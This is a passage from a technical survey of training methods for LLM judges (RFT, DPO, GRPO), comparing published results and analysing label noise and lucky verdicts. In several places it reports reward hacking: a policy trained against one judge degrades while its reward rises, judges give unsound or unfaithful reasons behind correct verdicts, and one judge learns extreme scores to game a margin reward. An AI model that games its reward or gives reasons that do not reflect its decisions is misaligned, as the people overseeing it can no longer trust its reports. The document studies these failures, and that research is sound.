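Accuracy barely differs between these judges, but the rate of unsound reasoning varies fivefold. One would expect rates well above the prediction from judges that use shortcuts. GPT-5's low rate suggests that many of its "errors" are reasoned disagreements with the annotators rather than failed guesses.

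Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, object to comparing explanations with a reference, because an explanation can differ from the reference and still be valid, or resemble it and still rest on unsupported claims. Even so, the measure showed a difference between two judges that accuracy missed. RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B score within a point of each other on three benchmarks. When Lai and colleagues used each as the reward model for training another language model, the one trained against Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the one trained against RRM-32B got sharply worse even as its reward rose. This compares only two judges, which may differ in other ways.

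*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. A user asked for advertisements for "Tips" with a limit of 100 characters. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose the answer that human experts preferred. The experts had listed four reasons, including that the rejected answer was too long and never named the product. o3 gave three of these reasons, while o3-mini gave none and instead praised the preferred answer for its emoji and for a heading that described the ads as within the limit.

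Training on verdicts alone can make a judge's reasoning worse. Wang, Liu and colleagues trained judges by GRPO with a reward for the right verdict. The share of the experts' reasons that the judge recovered fell from 25.1% to 21.1%, and the share of its stated reasons that praised one answer without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%. Lai and colleagues found a similar decline with PPO in a 14-billion-parameter judge, whose rate of unsound reasoning on HelpSteer3 rose from 40.0% to 46.9%. The rate did not rise in an 8-billion-parameter judge (45.8% before and 44.6% after). Both teams used reinforcement learning, so their results are only indirect evidence about RFT. But RFT uses the same signal, which cannot favour a careful trace over a careless one with the same verdict.

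### Mistaken labels

If the label is wrong, the filter rejects the traces that judged correctly and accepts the ones that did not. Suppose a judge agrees with a mistaken label 20% of the time. The chance that at least one of 15 independent samples supports it is

$$1 - 0.8^{15} \approx 0.96$$

More sampling makes it more likely that a bad label finds a supporting argument. The damage then depends on how many traces the trainer keeps. Suppose that 10% of labels are wrong and that the judge picks the truly better answer 80% of the time on every item:

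| Rule | Training traces that support a wrong label |
|---|---|
| Keep every accepted trace, any number of samples | 2.7% |
| Keep one, 4 samples | 6.2% |
| Keep one, 15 samples | 9.7% |
| Keep one, label given as a hint | about 10% |

Keeping every accepted trace removes nearly three-quarters of the label noise, because a mislabelled item yields three accepted traces out of 15 on average and a correctly labelled one yields 12. Keeping one trace per item, as *Self-Taught Evaluators* did, loses that advantage. In practice, a judge's samples on one item resemble each other, so some mislabelled items would yield no accepted traces even in 15 samples, and the figures for keeping one trace are somewhat too high.

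The last row of the table covers rationalization, in which STaR gives the model the right answer as a hint. On GSM8K, rationalization raised accuracy only from 10.1% to 10.7%, a much smaller gain than on CommonsenseQA. Zelikman and colleagues also found accepted reasoning that was just an assertion that the question implied the answer.

For a judge, the hint defeats the purpose of the filter. An accepted trace written without the hint shows at least that the judge could reach the labelled verdict unaided, but when the hint is given, nearly every trace ends in that verdict, even when the item is mislabelled or the judge does not understand it.

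The same problem can affect the reference explanations used to check reasoning. For datasets that contain only labels, Lai and colleagues gave Gemini-3-Pro the label and had it write the reference. When Gemini-3-Pro judged the pairs in one such dataset, PPE-Preference, on its own, it agreed with only 62.7% of the labels. For more than a third of the pairs, it therefore wrote a reference defending a verdict it did not reach on its own. If one of these labels is wrong, a check against the reference enforces the mistake.

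### A comparison with training on bare verdicts

If many accepted traces contain poor reasoning, training on them might do no better than training on the verdicts alone. *Verdicts Without Annotated Evidence* (Nayakanti, Gupta and colleagues, October 2026) compares the two on ContractNLI, which pairs each of several hundred contracts with the same 17 statements. The model must decide whether the contract supports each statement, contradicts it or does not mention it. Human annotators had marked the passages that justify each verdict of support or contradiction, and the researchers used these marks only for measurement.

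For RFT, Qwen3.5-9B, the model being trained, and the larger Gemma-4-31B each wrote one trace for each of 7,191 training items. After a wrong verdict, Qwen wrote 32 more traces for that item and Gemma wrote eight. This produced 75,334 traces, and 96.5% of the items had at least one with the right verdict.

The researchers then added a check on the quotations in the accepted traces. Each quotation scored 3 if it appeared word for word in the contract, 2 if it matched after normalising spaces and punctuation, 1 if at least 60% of its content words fell within one stretch of the text, and 0 otherwise. For each item, they kept the trace with the highest average score and broke ties in favour of the smaller model. The check ranked the traces but did not reject any for a poor score.

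The quotation score decided which trace was selected for only 21.8% of the items with an accepted trace. For 70.6%, the best traces tied, usually because every quotation was exact, and for the other 7.6% only one trace was available. Compared with taking the first accepted trace, the full selection rule raised the share of training traces with at least one correct passage from 83% to 90% and agreement with the human marks from 0.675 to 0.694. The best possible choice from the same traces would have raised agreement to 0.726.

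Label-only fine-tuning used the same model and one pass over the data. The table shows results on 2,091 items from 123 new contracts. For the 1,188 items with passages marked by people, evidence F1 combines precision and recall against those passages. The last column shows the share of those items for which every quotation is exact.

| Model | Verdict accuracy | Evidence F1 | Exact quotations |
|---|---|---|---|
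| Qwen3.5-9B, untrained | 0.747 | 0.493 | 59.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, RFT | 0.797 | 0.556 | 70.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, label-only | 0.896 | 0.564 | 72.9% |
| Gemma-4-31B, untrained | 0.786 | 0.625 | 77.5% |
| GPT-5.2, untrained | 0.808 | 0.493 | 48.7% |

Label-only fine-tuning scored 9.9 points higher on verdicts than rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT), with a 95% confidence interval of 8.3 to 11.5. The two methods were too close to separate on evidence, where the difference in F1 was 0.009, with an interval from −0.011 to 0.028. Label-only fine-tuning took 2.6 GPU-hours, compared with 9.7 for RFT including sampling. A second pass over the data did not help RFT, which then reached 0.796.

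The label-only model's training data contained no quotations, but the model gave one on 93.4% of the items with marked evidence when the prompt asked for it. Nayakanti and colleagues suggest that the original model could already find evidence and that better verdicts led to more quotations, since a verdict of "not mentioned" comes with none.

The model learned to quote evidence better from RFT's filtered traces. On the items with marked passages, it found 143 more of the passages than the untrained model, but got nine fewer verdicts right. All of its net gain in accuracy came from contracts that do not mention the statement.

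Several features of the experiment favoured the label-only model:

- It trained on the 253 items for which no sampled trace had the right verdict, and most of these concerned three of the 17 statements. Label-only fine-tuning led by 21 points on those three statements and by 8 on the other 14.
- The RFT model failed to produce a readable verdict on 39 test items, which accounts for about 1.4 points of the gap. The label-only model always produced one.
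- The statements are the same in every contract. A lookup table that predicts from the statement alone, without reading the contract, scores 0.659, so a model can learn a good deal from the labels that would not carry over to a new question.

Other features of the comparison favoured RFT. About a fifth of its training traces came from the larger model, and the evidence test used RFT's training prompt, which the label-only model had not been trained on.

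The study ran each method once, on one dataset with one model, and its authors decline to rank the methods. ContractNLI has been public since 2021, so the model may have already seen its labels. The gap in accuracy is still large enough to show that training on filtered reasoning does not always work better than training on the verdict alone. One possible reason is that most of the loss in RFT comes from the reasoning, while all of the loss in label-only fine-tuning comes from a short answer that the label confirms.

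Reasoning helps on other tasks, as STaR's results on CommonsenseQA and Xu and colleagues' results on finding wrong steps showed. It is probably most useful when the verdict requires several steps that the model cannot do in one. An experimenter can find out whether reasoning helps on a given task only by including a label-only model for comparison.

Accuracy is also a poor guide if people need to review the evidence. Among the untrained models, GPT-5.2 had the most accurate verdicts but the fewest exact quotations.

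### Requiring the right verdict in both orders

A trainer can filter out some lucky verdicts by showing the judge each pair in both orders and keeping the item only if both verdicts are right. The judge with 70% accuracy answers 40% of the items reliably and guesses on the other 60%. If its two guesses on an item are independent, both are right on a quarter of the guessed items, or 15% of the total. Lucky items then make up 15/55, or 27%, of those kept, compared with 43% for a single order. At 90% accuracy, the lucky share falls from 11% to 6%.

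How many guesses this filter removes depends heavily on whether the judge's guesses in the two orders are independent. A judge that picks the first answer whenever it is unsure can never guess right in both orders, so the filter removes all of its guesses. A judge that prefers the longer answer gives the same verdict both times, so the filter removes none of them.

Sun and colleagues ran two untrained judges on HelpSteer3 with each pair of responses in both orders, which allows a rough test of whether the judges were guessing. Averaged over the orders, Llama-3.1-8B was right about 64.6% of the time and Qwen3-8B about 69.7%. If they knew the answer for some pairs and guessed independently in each order on the rest, they should have been right in both orders on 46.9% and 54.5% of the pairs. The measured figures were 45.2% and 53.6%. The guessing model fits well, although position and length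 biases could also offset each other and give the same totals.

A trainer can also train the judge for this consistency. *FairJudge* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) added a preference-optimisation stage that teaches the judge to ignore answer order, length and formatting. Leaving out this stage lowered agreement with the labels by 1.1, 1.2 and 3.4 points on three test sets. The stage targets several biases at once, so it is unknown how much of the drop is due to answer order.

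### Requiring several samples to agree

Another option is to keep an item only if all of its samples reach the right verdict. With four samples and the same 70% judge, a guessed item passes one time in 16, so lucky guesses fall to about 9% of the kept items. The filter also removes almost all mislabelled items, because a judge that agrees with a wrong label 20% of the time does so four times in a row on only 0.16% of them.

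The filter discards many correctly labelled items. One with a pass rate of 0.8 survives only 41% of the time, and one with a pass rate of 0.5 survives 6%. The items left are mostly ones the judge already handles, which worsens the shortage of hard items in RFT data. The filter also doesn't catch a shortcut that the judge applies every time.

### Checking the reasoning

A more detailed label makes a lucky pass less likely without discarding so many items. In *Process Reward Models That Think*, Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) used RFT to train models that check each step of a mathematical solution. They kept a trace only if its decision on every step matched a human label. If each decision were a coin flip, a trace on a five-step solution would pass one time in 32. A trace that marks every step as correct still passes whenever the solution has no errors, and they acknowledge that some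 unsound traces may remain. When they filtered on the final verdict alone, the model was substantially worse despite having nearly twice as much training data.

Most preference data have no labels for individual steps, so other methods have a language model assess the reasoning. Sun and colleagues score each trace on three points: whether its claims match the two answers, whether it covers the important differences, and whether its assessments support its verdict. They combine the scores with a geometric mean so that broad coverage cannot make up for false claims. The method needs no reference explanation. They fine-tune on each item's highest-scoring trace among those with the right verdict, then add preference optimisation.

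The fine-tuning step by itself is RFT with stricter rules for choosing traces. It raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy in both orders on HelpSteer3 from 45.2% to 54.1%, but raised Qwen3-8B's only from 53.6% to 53.8%. Three of the eight traces per item came from GPT-4o, so some of Llama's gain may come from a stronger teacher.

The next table compares judges trained with and without a check on the reasoning. Each row uses the same starting model and training method.

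| Source of the check | Starting model | Test | Verdict only | With the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lai and colleagues | Qwen3-14B | HelpSteer3 | 75.5 | 76.3 |
| Lai and colleagues | Qwen3-14B | RewardBench 2, in pairs | 88.1 | 92.0 |
| Wang, Liu and colleagues | Qwen3-14B | RM-Bench | 83.6 | 86.7 |
| Wang, Liu and colleagues | Qwen3-14B | JudgeBench | 70.0 | 79.1 |
| Sun and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | RM-Bench | 63.3 | 67.0 |
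| Sun and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | RM-Bench | 73.5 | 76.2 |
| Sun and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | JudgeBench, both orders | 48.3 | 52.0 |

The check helped in every row, usually by three or four points, and it improved the reasoning more than the verdicts. In Lai and colleagues' 14-billion-parameter judge, the rate of unsound reasoning on HelpSteer3 was 29.2% with the check and 46.9% after training on verdicts alone. In the Alibaba experiment, one-sided praise fell from 62% of the stated reasons to almost zero. All these results come from reinforcement learning or preference optimisation, so the check could help plain RFT less.

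The checks also add information beyond the labels. Wang, Liu and colleagues use reasons written by human annotators, which few datasets contain. Lai and colleagues use references from Gemini-3-Pro, a much stronger model than the one in training. A baseline that uses only labels is therefore at a disadvantage against a judge trained with these checks.

A judge's written reasoning may be good and still have little to do with how the model reached its verdict. Sun and colleagues tested this by editing one answer in each of 1,000 pairs to change an important point, then checking whether the judge's assessment of that point also changed. The assessment changed 64.5% of the time before their training and 88.9% afterwards. They caution that even this does not show that the written reasons reflect the model's decision process.

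Checking the reasoning does not correct a wrong label, and removing doubtful labels can discard much of the data. Wang, Liu and colleagues had three people annotate each of 350 pairs for a creative writing test set and kept only the 207 on which the annotators agreed.

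## Adding the rejected judgments: preference optimisation against the baseline

The verdict filter discards every judgment trace that ends in the wrong verdict. The smallest change to RFT is to keep those traces, pair each one with an accepted trace for the same item, and train on the pairs with DPO. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced the method for answers that people had compared, whereas here the label determines which trace is preferred. In most experiments that compare RFT with DPO, DPO produces the more accurate judge, often by a wide margin, but few of these experiments change only the training loss.

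### What the rejected trace adds

The DPO loss for an item $q$ is $-\log\sigma(m)$, where $m$ is $\beta$ times the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of the accepted trace $t_w$ relative to that of the rejected trace $t_l$. One training step moves the model in the direction

$$\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla\log\pi(t_w\mid q) - \nabla\log\pi(t_l\mid q)\big]$$

The first gradient is an RFT step on the accepted trace, and the second makes the rejected trace less likely. The factor $\sigma(-m)$, which RFT lacks, is 0.5 at the start of training and about 0.05 once $m$ reaches 3, so a pair that the model already separates has little further effect.

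When a token follows the same context in both traces, its gradients are identical and the subtraction cancels them. If two 300-token traces begin with the same 250 tokens, only the last 50 tokens of each contribute to the gradient. RFT would apply five-sixths of its loss terms to tokens that appear in both the right and the wrong judgment. Ye, Li and colleagues (2024) offer a similar explanation in *Beyond Scalar Reward Model* for why SFT alone trains judges poorly. For some items, the correct trace finds logical errors in answer 1 and prefers answer 2, while for others it does the reverse. A model trained only on accepted traces may learn the common sentence pattern without learning to check which answer has the errors.

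A wrong label also does more harm in DPO than in RFT, because DPO trains the model against the traces that judged the item correctly, while RFT only discards them.

Another weakness is that the loss depends only on the gap between the two traces, so both can become less likely. If training lowers the log-probability of the accepted trace by 2 and that of the rejected trace by 5, then with $\beta = 0.1$ the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.55, even though the model is now about seven times less likely to write the accepted trace. Many trainers therefore add a likelihood term with a weight $\alpha$:

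$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \alpha\,\log\pi(t_w\mid q)$$

The added term is the RFT loss, so this version of DPO contains the baseline. In *Direct Judgement Preference Optimization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue that plain DPO suits cases where the preferred text need not be good in itself, whereas a trace with the right verdict is close to an exemplary answer. That view is generous, because many right verdicts rest on unsound reasoning. Ye and colleagues add the term to prevent over-optimisation, but give it a weight of only one millionth.

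### Items that yield no pair

An item on which all samples agree has no pair to offer. With pass rate $p$ and $N$ samples, the chance of getting at least one accepted and one rejected trace is

$$1 - p^N - (1-p)^N$$

With eight samples, an item with a pass rate of 0.95 almost always gives RFT a trace to train on, but gives DPO a pair only 34% of the time. At a pass rate of 0.05, the chance of getting training data from an item is 34% for both methods. DPO therefore trains on fewer easy items, and some of its advantage could come from this selection rather than from the rejected traces.

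Ye and colleagues fill the gap by telling the model which answer is better and having it write a judgment to match, once with the correct hint and once with the wrong one. Hints make the filter in RFT ineffective, but in a DPO pair both judgments come from hints, so the habit of arguing towards a given verdict appears in both and may partly cancel out.

The two traces can also come from different models. Yang and colleagues take the preferred trace from a stronger teacher and the dispreferred one from the current judge or a weaker one. The traces then differ in style as well as quality, and DPO can widen the margin between them by teaching the model to write like the teacher. Sampling both traces from the same model avoids this problem.

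### Generative Reward Models

Mahan and colleagues ran the comparison closest to a direct test. They started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and trained judges on UltraFeedback, a set of 61,000 preference pairs about general instruction following. They split the pairs into three parts, one for each round. In each round, the latest judge wrote traces for new items, and the team trained it further, using the accepted traces for the RFT version and pairs of accepted and rejected traces for the DPO version.

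With a vote over 32 judgments, the untrained judge agreed with 67.75% of held-out labels. RFT did not improve on this, at 67.4%, while DPO reached 73.9%. Scalar reward models and label-only fine-tuning scored about 73% to 74%, so on familiar data, adding the rejected traces made the reasoning judge only about as accurate as these simpler methods.

The team repeated the experiment on UltraInteract, a dataset of mathematics, coding and logic problems. They also used SFT to train judges on traces written with the label as a hint. The table shows scores after the third round, again with 32 votes. The paper's separate table of scores by round lists DPO at 73.6 on UltraFeedback, compared with 73.9 in the text.

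| Judge | Trained on UltraFeedback: held-out pairs | Trained on UltraFeedback: RewardBench | Trained on UltraInteract: held-out pairs | Trained on UltraInteract: RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, with reasoning | 67.8 | 77.8 | 68.8 | 77.8 |
| RFT | 67.4 | 77.1 | 80.1 | 72.0 |
| SFT on hinted traces | 73.2 | 69.5 | 90.8 | 58.2 |
| DPO | 73.6 | 82.6 | 90.2 | 79.2 |

The paper also gives a RewardBench score of 75.2 for the untrained judge. The judge's category scores (76.6 on reasoning and 78.0 on the rest) fit the other, higher figure better. Measured against either figure, RFT on UltraFeedback changed the score little.

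RFT gained 11 points on held-out UltraInteract pairs, and DPO gained 21. Scalar models scored higher still on those pairs, at about 94%, but their accuracy did not transfer to RewardBench's reasoning category, where the Bradley-Terry model trained on UltraInteract did worse than guessing. Label-only fine-tuning scored 70.8% in that category and DPO scored 87.2%. However, DPO's score on the other categories fell to 75.0%, three points below the untrained judge.

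Training on the hinted traces changes the ranking of the methods most. SFT on these traces uses the same kind of loss as RFT. It matched DPO on held-out pairs from both datasets, but the resulting judges scored well below the untrained one on RewardBench. Mahan and colleagues suspect that the model learned explanations unlike its own and could not produce good ones on unfamiliar items. The hinted runs also used a learning rate 20 times that of the RFT runs, so the kind of trace is not the only difference between them.

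In a further experiment, a stronger model wrote the traces for the first round of RFT, and the judge wrote its own from then on:

| Source of first-round traces | UltraFeedback, rounds 1 / 2 / 3 | RewardBench, rounds 1 / 2 / 3 |
|---|---|---|
| The judge itself | 68.6 / 67.7 / 67.4 | 77.3 / 77.6 / 77.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70.5 / 70.1 / 69.6 | 77.1 / 68.8 / 63.4 |
| GPT-4 | 62.9 / 68.6 / 71.7 | 69.6 / 75.6 / 78.3 |

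Training on GPT-4's traces first made the judge worse, but two rounds of training on the judge's own traces then raised it to four points above the untrained judge on UltraFeedback. A judge trained only on GPT-4's traces stayed at 62.6. The team concludes that training on the judge's own samples matters. The middle row complicates that conclusion, because the judge that started with the 70-billion-parameter model's traces kept losing accuracy on RewardBench while training on its own traces.

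### Other experiments with both methods

Three other teams compare a judge trained only on accepted traces with one trained with DPO. Ye and colleagues used Qwen2-7B-Instruct and commercial datasets of 50,000 to 120,000 human preferences. Wang, Xu and colleagues at Salesforce trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on traces from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. In *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability*, Yu, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B with traces from GPT-4o and from the judge itself.

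| Study | Test | Untrained | Accepted traces only | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | Creative writing | 53.6 | 54.6 | 72.4 |
| Ye and colleagues | Mathematics | 63.4 | 64.2 | 85.0 |
| Ye and colleagues | Code | 61.7 | 63.5 | 70.1 |
| Wang, Xu and colleagues | Average of seven pairwise benchmarks | 71.3 | 73.2 | 80.9 |
| Yu and colleagues | RewardBench | 87.0 | 87.7 | 91.8 |

Training on accepted traces alone gained less than two points in every row. The reasons for DPO's lead differ between the studies.

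The results from Ye and colleagues are the best evidence that item selection does not fully explain DPO's advantage over SFT, since hints can supply a pair for any item. When the team left out the hinted pairs and relied on repeated sampling, DPO scored 61.3, 77.4 and 68.2, still well above SFT on all three tests. But the SFT result is surprisingly weak. Mahan and colleagues found that SFT on hinted traces worked well on familiar data, and a scalar model trained on the same labels as Ye and colleagues' judge scored 69.4, 84.8 and 69.4. A better-tuned SFT run might have narrowed the gap.

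DPO did not fix the unsound reasoning that a check on the verdict alone misses. As Ye and colleagues trained on more pairs, GPT-4o rated the judge's explanations as more correct but less consistent with its verdicts. In one example, the judge correctly rejects an answer with an arithmetic error, but its explanation discusses presentation and never mentions the error. Ye and colleagues suspect that the verdicts improve faster than the explanations because the labels supervise only the verdicts.

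The Salesforce recipe trains on more than pairs of accepted and rejected traces. The teacher wrote 20 traces per item, and the team built 680,000 preference pairs. Of these, 70% contain full traces and 15% contain the same verdicts without the reasoning. In the remaining 15%, the judge reads an evaluation and reconstructs the answers it describes, and the original answers are preferred over a weaker model's attempt. Removing the verdict-only pairs lowered the pairwise average from 80.9 to 76.3, while removing the reconstruction task lowered it only to 80.3. Much of DPO's 7.7-point lead over SFT therefore depends on the verdict-only pairs.

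The gap between SFT and the full recipe nearly closes when the judge rates single answers. The average correlation with reference ratings was 0.55 for the untrained model, 0.66 after SFT and 0.68 with the full recipe. Imitation may be enough to teach a judge to use a rating scale, while choosing between two answers depends more on noticing how they differ.

Yu and colleagues used SFT followed by DPO. GPT-4o judged each item in both orders, and its traces went into the SFT set only if it chose the labelled answer both times. The items it failed went to the DPO stage. There, the fine-tuned judge wrote six traces for each item, and the team built preference pairs from these traces. Each stage used about 20,000 examples. The two stages together scored 92.7 on RewardBench, compared with 87.7 for SFT alone and 91.8 for DPO alone.

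These figures do not isolate the effect of the loss, because the SFT-only judge started from the pretrained model and the DPO-only judge from the instruction-tuned one. The SFT stage also used the items that GPT-4o found easy, while the DPO stage used the harder ones. The comparison does not include a judge trained by SFT on the accepted traces from the second stage, which would have separated the effect of the rejected traces from that of the harder items. On a benchmark of about 3,000 pairs, the differences of 0.7 and 0.9 points could be chance, but the five points that the second stage added are too large for that.

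Yu and colleagues set $\beta = 0.1$ for the DPO term and $\alpha = 0.2$ for the likelihood term. If their code follows the formula as written, the likelihood term pulls on the accepted trace four times as hard as the DPO term does at the start of training. In that case, the second stage is largely RFT with a push away from the rejected traces. If the code averages the likelihood term over the tokens, that term's pull is hundreds of times weaker for a trace of ordinary length.

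In more recent work on a related task, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) trained models to prefer legal answers that the supplied documents support. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* reports that SFT was consistently less effective than DPO. However, these models score an answer by its probability instead of writing a judgment. DPO adjusts that probability directly, so the test favours DPO more than a test of written verdicts would. Atla, a company that develops judges, also reports in its blog post *Selecting a training objective for an AI evaluator* that its SFT judge overfitted and did worse than the model it started from.

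### Why the same filter helped Self-Taught Evaluators

RFT did not improve the judge that Mahan and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback, yet *Self-Taught Evaluators* used a similar filter and raised a judge's RewardBench score from 75.4 to 88.3. Part of this conflict comes from the choice of test. The Self-Taught judge gained only 1.1 points on the human preferences in MT-Bench, so RFT did little for either judge on general preference data. The results still conflict on RewardBench, where one round added 8.5 points in *Self-Taught Evaluators* and almost nothing in Mahan and colleagues' study.

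The number of rounds cannot explain it, because the Self-Taught judge made most of its gain in the first round and the 8-billion-parameter judge did not improve over three rounds.

Using a teacher in the first round explains some of the difference. In that round, the Self-Taught judge's own traces produced a clear improvement, but only a little over half the gain from Mixtral's traces. In the experiments with Llama-3.1-8B, traces from stronger models did not reliably improve RewardBench scores, and in one case they lowered them sharply.

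Clear labels are neither necessary nor sufficient for RFT to work well. It did work with clear labels in Self-Taught Evaluators, which used pairs with one deliberately worse answer, and for Mahan and colleagues on UltraInteract, where answers are right or wrong. But Self-Taught Evaluators also reached 85.6 with human ratings in a single round, and the mathematics judge that Ye and colleagues trained on accepted traces gained only 0.8 points.

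Training settings may have limited RFT's gains. Mahan and colleagues used a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ for both RFT and DPO, while Yu and colleagues used $2\times10^{-5}$ for SFT and $10^{-6}$ for DPO. RFT still gained 11 points on UltraInteract at the lower rate, but a higher one might have helped on UltraFeedback. The vote over 32 judgments may also hide some of RFT's benefit. If RFT mainly makes a judge reach its usual verdict more reliably, voting already achieves much of the same effect.

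Model size is harder to rule out. The Self-Taught judge had 70 billion parameters, nearly nine times as many as the judge that failed to improve. Size cannot be the only factor, since the small judge did learn from UltraInteract, but a large model may have more unused ability for RFT to bring out. The starting scores are consistent with this. The untrained 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 judge scored 75.4 on RewardBench, about the same as the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 judge with 32 votes. In the comparison by Yu and colleagues, Llama 3.1 without any training as a judge scored 84.0 at 70 billion parameters and 65.7 at 8 billion. The large judge in *Self-Taught Evaluators* may therefore have started well below what it could do, while reasoning and voting had already raised the small judge's score. The prompts and model versions differ, so this is a guess. None of these studies ran RFT on two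 sizes of model with the same labels, sampler and training settings.

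## Online reinforcement learning for judges against the baseline

DPO trains on pairs of judgment traces collected beforehand, whereas online reinforcement learning keeps sampling from the judge as it trains. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on the verdict as the dominant way to train judges, usually with GRPO or a variant. In the published comparisons, GRPO judges mostly score five to nine points higher than RFT judges. It is hard to tell how much of this lead comes from reinforcement learning, because the RFT judges often learned from traces written by another model.

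### How GRPO trains a judge

GRPO gives a judge's trace a higher reward if its verdict matches the label. The verdict filter in RFT uses the same test, so neither method catches bad reasoning that leads to a correct verdict. GRPO also gives every token in a trace the same credit, including the tokens in which the judge chooses and weighs its criteria. If a dataset also contains people's written reasons for their preferences, the reward does not use them.

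Most trainers also penalise traces with the wrong format. The table shows the rewards in *Think-J* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2025), *J4R* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) and *JURIST* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), next to those that Wu and colleagues used. Malformed traces in the table are assumed to have no readable verdict.

| Study | Right verdict | Wrong verdict | Malformed trace |
|---|---|---|---|
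| Wu and colleagues | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Xu, Zhou and colleagues | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Qin and colleagues | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Huang and colleagues | 1 | 0 | −0.5 |

GRPO normalises rewards within each group, so only the relative spacing of the three rewards matters. The top three rows are equivalent because their rewards are evenly spaced. For a group with five right traces, two wrong ones and one malformed one, all three rows give advantages of +0.71, −0.71 and −2.12. The rewards in *Think-J* give +0.75, −0.96 and −1.82, so they penalise bad format a little less.

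When Huang and colleagues removed the format penalty, a Llama judge with 8 billion parameters fell from 84.1 to 80.3 on RewardBench, and a Qwen judge with 32 billion fell from 90.5 to 79.4. RFT needs no such penalty because the filter discards traces without a readable verdict.

Rewarding a judge for more than its verdict can lower its accuracy. In another experiment, the same team had the judge score both answers and based the reward on the margin between the scores. The judge learned to give extreme scores such as 0 and 100, and its accuracy with Qwen2.5-7B was 82.0, compared with 85.3 without the margin reward.

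Judges often reach the correct verdict by luck, so failed traces, which GRPO uses and RFT discards, might be more useful for training judges than for training models on mathematics. Testing this would require an experiment in which both methods learn from the same samples.

### Think-J

Huang and colleagues, at Alibaba, first fine-tuned the judge on only 707 examples. To select them, they took 10,000 pairs from a public preference dataset, kept those on which the judge had failed at least once in three attempts, and removed near-duplicates and inaccurate items. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the traces. It produces long reasoning followed by a short explanation, and the team kept only the explanation.

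The team then trained the judge further on preference data, once with DPO and once with online reinforcement learning. DPO required traces with both right and wrong verdicts, so they trained a second model, the critic, to write a judgment that matches a given verdict. When the judge got an item right, its own trace became the accepted one and the critic wrote a rejected one. When the judge got an item wrong, the critic wrote the accepted trace.

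The RFT baseline is supervised fine-tuning on only the accepted traces. On items the judge failed, the baseline therefore learns from traces whose writer already knew the label, much as in STaR's rationalization. The team mixed the 707 examples into every method's training data.

The next table gives RewardBench scores after training on HelpSteer2 and on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human preferences. The "Think-J" row shows the better of the DPO and reinforcement learning versions.

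| Method | Llama-3-8B, HelpSteer2 | Llama-3-8B, HH-RLHF | Qwen2.5-7B, HelpSteer2 | Qwen2.5-7B, HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, verdict only | 68.8 | 68.8 | 77.4 | 77.4 |
| Untrained, with reasoning | 58.8 | 58.8 | 77.5 | 77.5 |
| 707 examples only | 76.5 | 76.5 | 80.0 | 80.0 |
| Label-only fine-tuning | 54.6 | 72.2 | 83.5 | 77.0 |
| RFT | 74.8 | 72.2 | 79.8 | 79.7 |
| Scalar reward model | 83.9 | 79.7 | 77.3 | 79.0 |
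| Think-J | 84.1 | 81.1 | 85.3 | 82.0 |

Think-J beats RFT in every column, by 2.3 to 9.3 points. RFT never beats the judge trained on the 707 examples alone. With Qwen the difference is too small to matter, but with Llama, adding thousands of accepted traces lowered the judge's score by 1.7 points on one dataset and 4.3 on the other.

RFT was rarely the strongest alternative, however. After training on HelpSteer2, the scalar reward model came within 0.2 points of Think-J on Llama, and label-only fine-tuning came within 1.8 points on Qwen. Label-only fine-tuning on Llama scored 54.6, barely better than guessing, which looks more like a failed training run than a weakness of the method. The supervised runs shared one learning rate and one training length, which may not have suited some of them.

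The amount of sampling also differs. RFT made three passes over a fixed set of traces, while GRPO made ten passes over the items and sampled eight new traces per item on each pass, for a total of 80 per item.

Another experiment helps to separate the effect of the rejected traces from that of fresh sampling. It compares several ways of training on HelpSteer2, and the table adds the RFT scores:

| Training on HelpSteer2 | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
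|---|---|---|
| RFT | 74.8 | 79.8 |
| DPO, pairs sampled from the judge | 81.2 | 81.7 |
| DPO, critic's pairs | 83.2 | 83.3 |
| DPO, critic's pairs, no likelihood term | 81.2 | 82.5 |
| PPO | 73.2 | 79.8 |
| Reinforce++ | 84.1 | 84.5 |
| GRPO | 84.1 | 85.3 |

DPO with the critic's pairs uses the same accepted traces as RFT and adds the rejected ones. It closes 8.4 of the 9.3 points between RFT and GRPO on Llama and 3.5 of the 5.5 points on Qwen, so it achieves most of GRPO's lead over RFT without online sampling. GRPO scores 0.9 points higher than DPO on Llama and 2.0 points higher on Qwen, while chance alone moves a RewardBench score by about 0.7 points.

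The critic's hinted traces may explain RFT's poor performance, since earlier experiments found that judges trained on such traces do badly on unfamiliar items. DPO did better with the critic's pairs than with pairs sampled from the judge, which is evidence against this explanation, but DPO may cancel out the patterns that hinted traces share. Training RFT only on the judge's own accepted traces would have settled the question.

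PPO on Llama scored 1.6 points below RFT, so online sampling does not guarantee a better judge. The team suspects that PPO's reward-predicting network made training unstable.

These results need some caution because the paper prints identical rows for different experiments. The Qwen row for PPO repeats the Qwen row for RFT in all five columns, and the Llama row for Reinforce++ repeats the GRPO row. Two more Llama rows, both from experiments with the reward, match rows elsewhere. The GRPO and DPO scores on Llama recur in other tables under the same names, so they are probably right. The RFT score of 79.8 on Qwen isn't confirmed this way and may belong to PPO.

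### J4R

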